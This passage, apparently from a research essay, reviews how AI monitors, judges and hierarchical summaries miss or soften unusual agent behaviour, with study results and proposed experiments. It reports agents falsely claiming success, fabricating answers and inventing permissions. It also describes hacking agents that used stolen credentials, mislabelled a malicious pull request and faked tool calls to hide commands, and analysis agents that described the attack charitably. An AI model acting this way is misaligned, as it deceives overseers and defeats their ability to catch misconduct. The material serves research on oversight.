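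The researchers analysed one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, in detail. When the absent action was one that people seldom perform with the object in the clip, the model was right 57% of the time, compared with 23% for the most common actions. Accuracy also fell from 66% to 49% as the action became more typical of the setting, and from 41% to 18% as it became a more typical neighbour of another action. A habit of answering "yes" can't explain the decline, because each question was asked in both a positive and a negative form. This is among the best evidence that typicality itself produces errors, although it comes from a small model.

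Among the actions most common with an object, the model did much better on those specific to that object (67%) than on those people perform with nearly everything, such as picking it up or putting it down (22% to 30%). It may have relied more on a rough idea of what people generally do than on a detailed script for the object. The equivalent in an agent's run might be a generic step like "the agent opened the record", which fits almost any task and which few overseers would question.

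Chen and colleagues also cut clips short before a predictable ending, such as a diver entering the water, and asked the models to describe what the person did. Nine of the ten models included the missing ending in 36% to 67% of their descriptions. Tarsier2-7B did so in only 5.7%, so a model of this size can largely avoid the error.

Qwen3-VL-8B was less likely to say correctly that the diver had not entered the water when the clip stopped later in the dive. Its accuracy was 80% when the clip stopped a tenth of the way through, 14% at four tenths and below 1% at seven tenths. By then the diver was in mid-air, and the model's inference that the diver entered the water was obviously correct about the real dive. A monitor could make the same kind of inference from a final screenshot in which the agent's cursor is on the "Send" button. It would usually be right that the agent sent the email, but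 if someone had stopped the run at that moment, it would wrongly report that the email was sent.

### Descriptions without a hint

Most of these tests asked the model about what the researchers had changed. An overseer often can't do this because they don't know that anything unusual happened. *FADE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, prepared for a 2027 conference) measured how much models depend on the question. It used pairs of videos, one real and one showing something impossible, and tested models in three ways: with a question and a list of possible answers, with the question alone, and with only a general instruction to describe the video.

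A model scored a point only if it was right about both videos in a pair:

| | Question and options | Question only | Free description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 84.0% | 40.4% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.4% | 35.5% | 22.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3% | 25.4% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.3% | 27.3% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after Zhao's training | 84.6% | 76.5% | 57.0% |

The last column is the closest this literature comes to a monitor's report. When describing videos freely, GPT-5.6 passed on 99.0% of the real ones but only 25.8% of the impossible ones, so an overseer who read its descriptions would have learned of roughly one in four impossible events. GPT-5.6 is newer than GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI described as its monitor in March 2026.

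These scores don't show how often GPT-5.6 described a normal event in place of the impossible one (an intrusion), because it may sometimes have left the event out (an omission). Free description is also a harder format, and Zhao and colleagues report no human scores for comparison. But the training results suggest that the low scores are not inevitable. An 8-billion-parameter model that had practised finding the odd event with less and less help scored more than twice as high as GPT-5.6.

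### Judging agents by their screens

Researchers have also tested models on screenshots from real agents' runs. These tests are closer to monitoring than tests that use films of candles and divers, but they lack matched pairs, so they are more useful for locating judges' errors than for explaining them.

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs of agents using Android apps and had people label each run a success or a failure. They tested six methods of judging the runs with each of five models (Qwen2.5-VL-72B, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, GLM-4.6V and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. Some runs were evidently hard to classify, since pairs of human labellers agreed only 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences.

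For two of the models, Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. There were 48 for GPT-5-mini and 78 for Qwen. In eight of the GPT-5-mini cases and 17 of the Qwen cases, the judges accepted a failed run because the screen looked like success, without checking the answer. Wang and colleagues call this *surface UI (user interface) match*.

Accepting a failed run as a success is the best candidate for a schema-driven error among the results on screens. People and models both learn what a completed task looks like, and a familiar final screen fits that schema even when the agent has booked the wrong date. GPT-5-mini's judges also made the opposite mistake in nine cases, rejecting successful runs because the success took an unfamiliar form. Both mistakes make sense if the judges compare the screen with a fixed idea of what success looks like.

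Other errors in the study have simpler explanations. In 27 cases, Qwen's judges overlooked a condition in the task, such as a request for the *nearest* car park, and in another 27 they accepted a half-finished task. These verdicts make the run look more normal than it was, but a judge could also reach them by losing track of the instructions. In 12 cases, GPT-5-mini's judges relied on the last screenshot instead of the whole record and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier, which made a normal run look like a failed one.

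Some systems convert screenshots into text before they judge a run, which can remove evidence. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents' answers to web tasks rest on what the agents saw. Its main judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, first lists the text and visual cues in each screenshot and then works from the list. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the list left out the relevant details, so the later stages could not confirm a true claim.

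This error is not schema-driven, and it made a good answer look unsupported. The same omission would be more dangerous if the photo had contradicted the agent, because the judge would then have only the agent's plausible answer and a list with nothing against it. Overall, extraction still helped a great deal. With the same judge model, agreement with people was 89% to 97% when the judge used the extracted list and 58% to 72% when it used the images directly.

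Nam and colleagues also found agents filling in answers they had not found. One agent, asked what the health website WebMD says about burnout, reached a search page with only loosely related results, such as "Diabetes Burnout", and reported that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition. That is a reasonable guess about a health website, but the agent never saw a page confirming it. The agent based on Gemini appeared to succeed in 83.2% of the 220 tasks, and in 12.7% it did so without having seen the evidence that the task required. If a monitor defers to such an answer, it repeats the agent's guess in its own report.

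*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes something much like a monitor's report. It compares the screenshots before and after each action, notes what changed, and combines these notes into a narrative of the run. A judge reads the narratives of several attempts at the same task and chooses the best. With ten attempts by GPT-5 Mini, this method completed 60.2% of tasks, compared with 56.0% when the judge used screenshots alone.

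The researchers also checked the judge's choices among attempts by GPT-5. Human reviewers put the judge's accuracy at 92.8% on the 159 tasks where at least one attempt had succeeded and another had failed. Eight of the 12 remaining failures came from false details in the narratives. One narrative, for example, omitted the minus sign from a number. Zooming in on the screenshot helped little with such errors.

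A missed minus sign is probably an error of visual perception, but expectation could also have contributed, since positive numbers are more common than negative ones. To help separate the two explanations, an experimenter could put the same small minus sign in a column of sales, where it is unusual, and in a column of refunds, where every number has one. The model would miss the sign about equally often in both columns if the cause were perception alone, and more often in the sales column if expectation contributed.

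### The latest models

Models have improved quickly, so Vo's 2% on animal legs shouldn't be taken as the current state of the art. The newest commercial models in the studies above are GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) documents consistent weaknesses in models on visual questions that people find easy. Its 2,876 short questions cover skills from reading text to tracking moving objects.

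Such weaknesses matter for monitors because even rare misreadings add up over a long run. A monitor that read 97% of screenshots correctly would misread about six in a run of 200. But these weaknesses don't show that schemas cause the errors, because a model can also misread a picture in ways that don't match its expectations.

A short question also gives the model a cue about what to look for. GPT-5.6 did well on impossible videos with such cues but missed about three quarters of the impossible events without them. So the newest models need the same free-description test before anyone can say how well they would report an unusual screen.

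## Reports from agent transcripts

No published study has yet tested for schema-driven errors in monitors' reports on agents. The closest evidence is a field case in which three investigators had to rely on such reports and described how the reports went wrong. Most other studies of models that read transcripts score only the models' verdicts, although a few also quote their explanations.

### The Hugging Face investigation

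METR and Redwood Research reviewed the Hugging Face hack of July 2026. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It ran as multiple "analysis agents", often with their own sub-agents, that looked for patterns and picked out excerpts for people to check.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators tried to check this work but had to defer to much of it. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

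The most relevant error was in an analysis agent's account of a *pull request*, a proposed change to shared code. A hacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious pull request to a private Hugging Face repository, falsely labeling it as routine diagnostics. The account did not make clear that the pull request was malicious and deceptive, and the investigators considered it substantially misleading. When they had another analysis agent review the episode, it suggested that the account might have overstated the concern. It reasoned that the hacking agent had approval from the message board where the agents coordinated their attack, and that, for all the hacking agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved too.

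Both analyses made an attack look more like ordinary software work, as a schema-driven error would. The investigators did not see either analysis agent lie outright and had no specific evidence that either deliberately understated the deception.

Another write-up described an agent that others were pressing to risk its own run in an experiment. The agent's reasoning suggested that it would agree, but it was unclear from the write-up whether the analysis agent had confirmed that the experiment took place. The investigators pointed this out, but a less careful reader could easily have assumed from the agent's reasoning that the transcript recorded the experiment.

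Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, later wrote on X that the outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He added that a single analysis agent could itself read only a tiny fraction of the data and might struggle to get useful work out of its sub-agents.

The same model did much better on a narrow task with a checkable answer. The investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and asked an analysis agent to find where in the transcripts an agent had written each one. It located the exact tool call for 93 and found a likely author for most of the rest.

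Broad searches were less reliable. An early search for deception missed that some agents had faked tool calls, so that their transcripts showed one command while the computer ran another. A later search specifically for tampering led to at least 96 transcripts with such fakes, though it still missed some. The investigators had also received many more transcripts by then, so the narrower question may not fully explain the improvement. But the pattern resembles the tests with impossible videos, which GPT-5.6 described far better when asked a specific question.

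These fakes also weaken the assumption that a transcript shows what the agent did. A monitor could report a recorded command correctly and still be wrong about what ran. The investigators found only fakes that were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

The investigators believe a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. Nobody has tested this by giving people the same transcripts. The investigators got somewhat better results by changing their prompts, so the original prompts may have caused some of the errors.

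### Why the accounts were charitable

The difficulty of the task explains some of the errors. The transcripts were enormous, and even the investigators found the agents' messages cryptic. But difficulty alone should produce errors in every direction, and it is a poor explanation for the pull request case. One analysis agent had found the episode and written it up, and the other was reviewing it, so neither can have overlooked it.

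A script of ordinary software work fits better. Developers routinely submit diagnostic code and ask colleagues to approve it, so a reader with this script in mind would find both the label and the approval reassuring. The reviewing agent even treated a message board full of hacking agents as a team with the authority to approve changes. But the transcripts also contained a lot of open discussion of hacking, which should have brought a very different script to mind.

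It is also unclear how well models know what is typical. *Hey, guess what* (Chi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in most of its experimental settings, models lacked the commonsense knowledge needed to judge how typical an event is. A model might still be influenced by regularities that it can't state when asked, but the result makes it risky to assume that a monitor's scripts match its overseer's.

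The investigators' own explanation is that GPT-5.6 Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. They worried that this made its accounts too charitable. They also worried that the accounts exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents' activities were. A script of ordinary work can't easily explain the exaggeration, because it would make those activities look less remarkable. Adopting the agents' perspective could explain both the charity and the exaggeration if the agents thought their projects were justified and important.

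Sympathy between related models is harder to assess. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, and the investigators say that their method would not have worked if the model had been deceiving them. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra said that they did not think the model was deliberately holding back, but that they would have found it very hard to tell. Sympathy need not involve deception, since a model may simply be persuaded by reasoning that resembles its own.

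Acceptance of the agent's framing fits the evidence best of these explanations. A schema could still have contributed, because the "diagnostics" label was a good disguise only if diagnostics are routine. The investigators chose this single episode as an example, and they don't report how many accounts were misleading in this way or how many were accurate.

Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one thing about the episode at a time and asking for new accounts:

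| Change | Explanation tested | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's reasoning, messages and labels, and keep the commands and their results | Acceptance of the agent's framing | The accounts call the submission malicious |
| Replace the pull request with an equally deceptive but less routine act | Script of ordinary work | The accounts become more critical |
| Have an equally capable model from another developer read the transcript | Sympathy between related models | The other model is more critical |
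| Cut the transcript to the steps around the pull request | Difficulty | The accounts become more accurate |

The investigators' final batch, with 1,074 transcripts from an unreleased OpenAI research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, would allow a rough version of the test for sympathy. If Sol described other copies of itself more kindly than it described the research model, that would be some evidence of sympathy, although both models come from OpenAI and their agents may have behaved differently.

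### Judges that believe the agent

Studies of automated verdicts on agent runs provide the numbers missing from the investigation. For *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs by agents that used websites to shop, search, post on forums and do office tasks. Experts labelled each run as a success or a failure, and 12 automated judges then did the same.

More than 30% of the runs that each judge called successful had failed. The best judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%. It usually overestimated agents' success rates. On one set of tasks, it put an agent's success rate at 52.6%, while the experts put it at 33.3%. Two experts agreed on 89.3% of runs in a check on part of the data. These judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, so they probably made more errors than the monitors companies use now.

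The judges' explanations are more useful than their scores. In one run, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote in its reasoning that it had picked the right one, and the judge repeated this claim. In another run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then declared success, and the judge wrote that the agent had "applied the filter".

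Both errors look like deference to the agent's account. Most of the judges could read the agent's reasoning and actions but saw only the last page it had visited, so they could check little of what it said about earlier pages. A monitor with the full transcript can check more, so deference is harder to justify.

A third case looks more like a schema-driven error. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the cereal, put it in the shopping cart and stopped. It told the user only that it had found the cereal, but the judge wrote that it had "successfully identified and purchased" it. Payment is the familiar next step after adding an item to an online cart, and the judge reported that step although it never took place.

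The error can't come from the agent's reply, but it could come from the user's request, which contained the word "buy". The judge may have described the requested task instead of filling in a purchase from its script for shopping. An experimenter could test this by keeping the run the same and changing the request to "put the cereal in my cart". If the judge still reported a purchase, it would be relying on that script.

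Lù and colleagues also asked the judges whether an agent had repeated itself without making progress, and whether it had done unnecessary things that might have side effects. A summary could easily omit such behavior. A judge based on GPT-4o mini missed 83% of the repetitive runs when it saw both a screenshot and a text outline of the final page, but only 41% when it saw neither. The final page may have drawn the judge's attention away from how the agent got there. In both conditions, only about 7% of the runs it flagged for side effects had any.

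In the last published example, the agent found the travel time the user had asked for but reported the task as impossible instead of giving the answer. The judge correctly noted that the travel time was on the screen, but it misread the agent's final action and accepted the run. This error also made the run look more normal, though a simple misunderstanding of the action would have led to the same mistake.

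### False claims of success

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how often agents wrongly report success, such as when an airline's agent tells a customer about a $686 refund that is missing from the airline's database. In 9,876 simulated customer-service runs, these *false successes* accounted for 616 of the 1,730 failures.

Some of these claims may themselves be schema-driven errors that the agent made about its own work. Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely claimed success in 79% of its failures, the highest rate of the eight models. In its written reasoning, it tended to explain why the action should have worked without checking whether it had. An agent that requests a refund through a payment tool can usually expect the refund to go through, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking seems to have reported that expectation as the result.

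Advani gave five judges a mixture of runs and measured how well they could tell false successes from real ones. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. These are the results for three of the judges:

| What the judge read | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
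|---|---|---|---|
| The whole transcript | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 |
| The transcript without the agent's last message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 |
| Only the user's requests and the tool results | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 |
| The transcript and the full task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 |

No judge scored above 0.640 in any condition. Advani attributes this to judges taking confident closing language as evidence of success. Among failed runs, three judges gave failure scores that were 0.27 to 0.36 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure.

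That is good evidence that the agent's words influence judges, but the table suggests they are not the main problem. If judges failed mostly because they believed the agent, their scores should have been much better when they could no longer read what it said. The scores barely changed, and with only about 200 runs in each comparison, differences of a few hundredths may be chance. Something else in the transcripts must have been hard for the judges. They may have assumed that a normal-looking series of lookups and tool calls had led to the normal result, or been unable to work out what the database should contain at the end. The experiment can't distinguish these two explanations.

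Advani also trained a simple classifier on the words in the agents' closing messages, and reports that it caught 72% of false successes when allowed to flag 10% of runs, while the best judge caught 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of the runs in the judge's sample but about 7% in the classifier's. At 45%, flagging 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of false successes. The classifier also scored well above the judge on AUROC, which doesn't depend on this proportion, reaching 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. Its score fell below 0.70 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

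A second experiment used records from AppWorld, a set of tasks involving apps such as email and music. The judges saw only the commands that each agent had sent, and the best judge scored 0.54. But all the runs in this test had failed, and the agents claimed success in half of them and admitted failure in the other half. A judge that confidently and correctly called every run a failure would have scored 0.5, so the result doesn't show that the judges believed the false claims.

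*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) scores agents' own reports in three categories, and a test of monitors would need the same kind of scoring. The agents review a set of files and may not open all of them. An agent *overclaims* if it says it read files in full when it never opened at least one of them. It makes an *admission* if it discloses the gap, and an *omission* if it says nothing either way.

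Judges do much better when researchers tell them which kinds of fault to look for. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined customer-service runs that reached the right result by breaking the rules, such as giving a correct refund without checking eligibility. People confirmed 89.3% of a random sample of 150 judge assessments. In a separate check of 131 improper successes, they confirmed 92% to 95% of the faults the judge reported. That check covered only reported faults, so it can't show how many the judge missed. The results agree with the trajectory-judge study, in which a judge with a list of possible faults caught every skipped check.

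The same study suggests that improper successes are common. When the researchers stopped counting them as successes, GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%, and a Mistral model's rate on airline tasks fell from 40% to 9%. If agents break procedure this often, a monitor that learned about refunds mostly from human writing would wrongly expect agents to handle them as people do, and its report would make the run look typical of people instead of agents.

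Judges don't always fill gaps in the agent's favour. In their study of phone apps, Wang and colleagues describe judges that rejected completed tasks because no screenshot explicitly confirmed an irreversible step, such as a deletion. A judge that automatically filled in the missing steps of every familiar sequence would not have rejected these tasks for that reason.

### Unusual details in summaries

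A monitor's report is a kind of summary, and researchers have checked summaries of other records more closely. The clearest example of an anomaly disappearing from a summary comes from *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026), which tested models that summarise a day of readings from patients at home. One patient had a systolic blood pressure of 177, above the study's limit of 140, but the model wrote that blood pressure "remained within normal limits".

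*Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) uses this example to support the view that missed abnormalities may be more dangerous than invented findings. It is a single case chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. It also doesn't show whether the model expected a normal reading or failed to find the high one. Comparing the model's summaries of two otherwise identical records, one with a reading of 127 and the other 177, would at least show whether it used the reading.

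Monitoring resembles the clinical task in that both models condense a long, mostly uneventful record for someone who wants to know about exceptions. But a clinician can set a blood pressure limit in advance. Most of what an agent might do has no such limit, so the monitor's task is harder and its omissions are harder to count.

Summaries of research papers can also lose the limits on the papers' conclusions. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared summaries of medical articles written by models with summaries of the same articles written by people. Three of the models, taken together, were significantly more likely than the human writers to state conclusions more broadly than the articles did. In the paper's main tests, most models overgeneralised even when prompted for faithful, detailed summaries. A monitor would make a similar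 error if it reported that "the agent checked each order" when the agent had checked all but one.

Models may also omit an unusual detail for reasons unrelated to its being unusual. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) cites research showing that what models treat as important in a text only weakly matches what people consider important. Position also matters a little. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), summaries of product reviews and news interviews resembled the beginning of the source slightly more than the middle or the end. Average similarity was 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning, depending on the model and the texts, and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. Experimenters can control for position by placing the same odd event at different points in a transcript.

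Of these studies, only Chu's uses records of agents at work. It examines agents' summaries of their own runs. Between 0.1% and 1.3% of the readable summaries included an authorisation that the record did not support, so the agent began its next stretch of work with a permission nobody had given. Unsupported restrictions were more common. Most seemed to arise when somebody rejected a request and the agent turned that rejection into a general rule in its summary. This resembles the overgeneralisation in summaries of research, and it makes the agent's situation look more orderly than it was.

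These rates are low, and the models were summarising their own work, not another agent's. The rates may be underestimates, because the AI readers that confirmed the errors examined only summaries flagged by an automatic rule.

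## What is lost when summaries are summarised again

An error in a summary can spread if another model works from the summary instead of the record. This happens with agents that summarise their own history, and it can happen in monitoring systems that use *hierarchical summarisation*, where models summarise parts of the record and then summarise those summaries. A company can use this method when a run is too long for one model to read or when it has too many agents. The overseer who reads the final summary is in much the same position as the last person in one of Bartlett's chains of retellings.

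### How the method works

Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe the system Anthropic built to look for misuse after it first let Claude operate computers, in October 2024. It has four steps:

1. A model reads one interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. It writes a structured summary of a few hundred tokens, covering what the user wanted and any real-world outcome.
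2. A model reads up to several hundred of these summaries, usually all from one user. It writes a report on the overall pattern of use and cites representative interactions.
3. The model assigns the pattern to a harm tier, which determines whether a person reviews it.
4. The reviewer starts with the report. If it suggests a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of the others.

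The method can catch harms that no single interaction reveals. A request to click a button on a website may come from a developer testing the page or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Only the pattern across many requests distinguishes them. The summarising model can also flag harms that nobody listed in its instructions, as it did when users tried to buy ingredients for explosives.

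Length is the other reason to use it. The longest interactions shrink roughly a thousandfold in the first step. At that rate, one layer of summaries would reduce the 130 billion tokens from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project to 130 million, still far too many for a person to read. A second layer would reduce them to the length of a novel, and a third to a paragraph.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of first-layer summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough to decide whether the use was harmful, and 98% complete enough. Those are good results for a 2024 model. But the figures include summaries with minor deficiencies, and a rater might well consider a skipped routine check minor. If the 96% held for every user, a report based on 200 interactions would rely on about eight inaccurate summaries.

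Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the second layer is harder to check because it contains more abstract inferences. They found its reports highly reliable in practice, but reviewers opened the underlying interactions only when a report suggested a violation. Reviewers could therefore correct false alarms, but they had no reason to check a report that made harmful use look ordinary.

Some monitors also rely on summaries while the agent is still working. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate a screen. The guardrail judges each action using step-by-step notes, like those in Gonzalez-Pumariega's system, instead of the earlier screenshots, so it can't go back and correct a wrong note.

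### Details that disappear and details that shrink

If a record passes through four layers of summaries, and each layer keeps a particular detail with probability 0.9, the detail reaches the overseer with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. About a third of such details are lost, although each layer looks fairly reliable on its own.

The average can also hide large differences between details. Suppose half of the details are striking and every layer keeps them, while the other half are dull and each layer keeps them with probability 0.8. The average for the first layer is again 0.9. After four layers, all the striking details survive, but only about 41% of the dull ones do. The research on eyewitnesses suggests that a skipped check or a refund to the wrong order would often be among the dull details.

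A detail can also survive in a weaker form. Say the shop's agents usually open two customer records per refund, and one agent opens 12. If each report keeps 0.8 of the deviation from the norm, the excess of ten falls to 8, then 6.4, then about 5.1. After three retellings, 0.8³ = 0.51 of the deviation remains, and the overseer reads that the agent opened about seven records. In general,

xₙ = μ + rⁿ(x₀ − μ)

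where x₀ is the true value, μ is the usual one, r is the share of the deviation that each retelling keeps, and xₙ is the value after *n* retellings.

Models rarely miscopy a single number from a short text, so this kind of shrinkage probably affects wording more often than numbers. A report that the agent "tampered with a delivery date" might become "changed the date" in the next summary and "updated the order" in the last, even though each is a reasonable paraphrase of the one before.

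### Where a long chain of retellings ends

The formula assumes that reports move towards the norm. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved that this happens under certain conditions. They studied how languages change as each generation learns from the last, but their argument applies to any chain in which each member learns from the one before.

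Each learner sees only what the previous learner produced and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with a prior expectation. The learner then picks an interpretation at random, weighted by posterior probability, and produces new material from it. If all the learners share the same prior, the chain converges to that prior, so in the long run each interpretation turns up as often as the learners expected before seeing anything.

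To see why, let *h* be an interpretation and *d* the material passed on. If interpretations already occur with the frequencies in the prior, P(h), the next learner's interpretation h′ has the distribution

Σ_d P(h′ | d) Σ_h P(d | h) P(h) = Σ_d P(h′ | d) P(d) = P(h′)

so the frequencies stay the same. Chains that start elsewhere move towards this balance, provided that every interpretation has some chance of eventually leading to every other.

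The refund monitor from the earlier Bayesian example shows how quickly this can happen. It starts with a 98% probability that a refund was checked and misses one check in 20, so when it finds no check, it assigns a 29% probability that the check was skipped. Suppose it reports a skipped check in 29% of those cases and a completed check in the rest. Each later monitor reads only the previous report and has the same starting probability and error rate.

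| Number of reports | Check skipped: final report is correct | Check done: final report wrongly gives it as skipped | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.0% | 1.4% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 9.4% | 1.8% | 0.08 |
| 3 | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0.02 |
| 4 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 0.01 |

D, the measure from the section on matched pairs, falls almost to zero. Agents do skip about 2% of checks, so by the fourth report the monitors are right about refunds in general, but their reports give the overseer almost no information about this refund.

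Griffiths and Kalish's earlier paper, *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, showed that the speed depends on how much information each learner passes on. If the monitors overlooked only one check in 1,000, the fourth report would still be correct about 83% of skipped checks. The theorem describes the end of a long chain, but a monitoring pipeline may have only two or three layers, so the accuracy of each layer matters a great deal.

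People behave roughly as the theorem predicts, at least in a simple task. In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) had people learn how one quantity depended on another and pass on what they had learned. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that the chains settled on a rising straight line within one to four generations, whatever relationship they started with. It also cites evidence that similar dynamics can appear when learners are not Bayesian, so imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction seems to be enough.

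If learners always choose the most probable interpretation, the chain exaggerates their expectations. The refund monitor would write "checked" every time, because a completed check is always more likely than a skipped one, so even the first report would be useless for finding skipped checks.

Language models don't always sample from a range of possible answers. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, told models how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and asked how many heads to expect in 100. They simulated ten new flips at the predicted rate, reported the result to the model, and repeated the process. GPT-4o-mini mostly gave back the proportion it had seen, even at a temperature of 1. (Temperature is the setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words.)

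A chain like this eventually ends at all heads or all tails, because sooner or later ten flips come up the same and the prediction then never changes. A chain that starts with seven heads in ten should end at all heads about 70% of the time. Someone who assumed that GPT-4o-mini was sampling would wrongly conclude that by default it treats coins as completely biased. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's chains instead settled around half heads wherever they began. In a second task, predicting how long a person would live, all the models' chains converged regardless of the starting point.

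Even if a chain of monitors always ended with "the agent checked eligibility", that alone wouldn't prove that the monitors expected the check. Cui and Yu suggest starting some chains from normal runs and others from runs where the agent skipped the check. If both sets end with the same mixture of reports, a shared expectation is the likely cause. If the endings still depend on the starting point, the monitors may just be copying with errors.

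### Telephone games with language models

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 steps, with a language model working from the previous step's output each time. They tracked the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. The final texts often differed substantially from those after one step, so testing a single summary can miss a bias that builds up. Texts were drawn more strongly towards a common end point when the instructions were more open-ended, such as to take inspiration from the text, than when the model had to rephrase it without changing its meaning.

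In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small open models translate short texts into another language and back, up to 100 times, then checked the results against the originals for factual accuracy. With news articles, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell about 4.5 times as fast through Thai as through French. A lower temperature and more restrictive prompts reduced the distortion but didn't eliminate it.

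In one example, the original story was about a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell off and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds of summarising, the car was only damaged. After ten, the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000 because a rock fell from it, and after 100, that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation following a collision and an explosion.

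Explosions aren't typical of road accidents, so the later versions don't look schema-driven. The change after two rounds is more relevant to a monitoring pipeline, because it made the accident sound less serious while keeping the story believable. The later versions also keep the figure of 50,000 but attach it to something else, the same kind of error as Lew and Howe's misplaced teapot. This is one chosen example from a small model translating through Thai, so it illustrates possible errors but doesn't show how common they are.

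Low temperature is only a partial fix. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had four models repeatedly rephrase single sentences. When the models always chose the most probable next word, most chains soon repeated one sentence or cycled through a few. With sampling, GPT-4o-mini wrote an average of 24 to 31 different sentences in 50 steps, depending on the source. After 450 steps, at least about two thirds of its chains were still producing new sentences.

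A chain can also become stable after an error. With no randomness, Llama 3.1 8B turned "We begin with a prologue" into a sentence about how "the story" begins, and never returned to "we" in the steps shown. That change is harmless, but a chain of monitors could in the same way keep reporting that an eligibility check was completed when it wasn't. Low temperature makes later retellings more consistent with each other but doesn't restore what the first one lost.

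Telling agents to be accurate also slows the loss of meaning. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) repeats an earlier telephone game with 15 agents, who had been told to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". When agents did not get this instruction, the meaning drifted significantly faster. These agents did not differ significantly from agents told to be as inaccurate as possible, but that comparison was noisy (P = 0.079), so the two groups may well differ. The results still suggest that a monitor's prompt should ask for accuracy.

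That experiment measured the overall similarity of meaning between messages, which is a weak test for a monitor. A report saying that an agent checked eligibility could score as very similar to one saying that it didn't, because the two have nearly the same wording and subject. None of these chain experiments measured whether texts became more typical of the events they described, and most used rephrasing or translation, which leaves out much less than summarising does.

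A direct test would summarise matched pairs of transcripts one, two and three times, calculating D after each round. A control group would write equally short reports directly from the transcripts. Without it, the experimenter couldn't tell whether details disappeared because of repeated summarising or because the final report was short.

### Why summaries can still improve detection

In one test, adding layers of summaries made monitors better at catching harm. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 52 malicious computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or installing a hidden account. Monitors that followed the agents step by step usually caught between 65% and 85% of the tasks. Anthropic's two-stage summarising method improved this by up to 13%, or roughly five to seven more tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet gained more from it than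 the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Tian and colleagues attribute the gain to seeing the run as a whole. Copying photographs into an upload folder may be part of a backup or the start of a theft, and a monitor often can't distinguish the two from the command alone. A summary of the run can connect the copying to what the agent did before and after.

A harmful pattern can still be detected when details are lost, because it usually leaves several traces. In the example above, one detail survived four layers with a probability of 0.66. If five details each reveal the pattern and survive independently, the chance that at least one reaches the overseer is 1 − 0.34⁵, or 99.5%. A skipped eligibility check leaves only one trace, so it lacks this redundancy.

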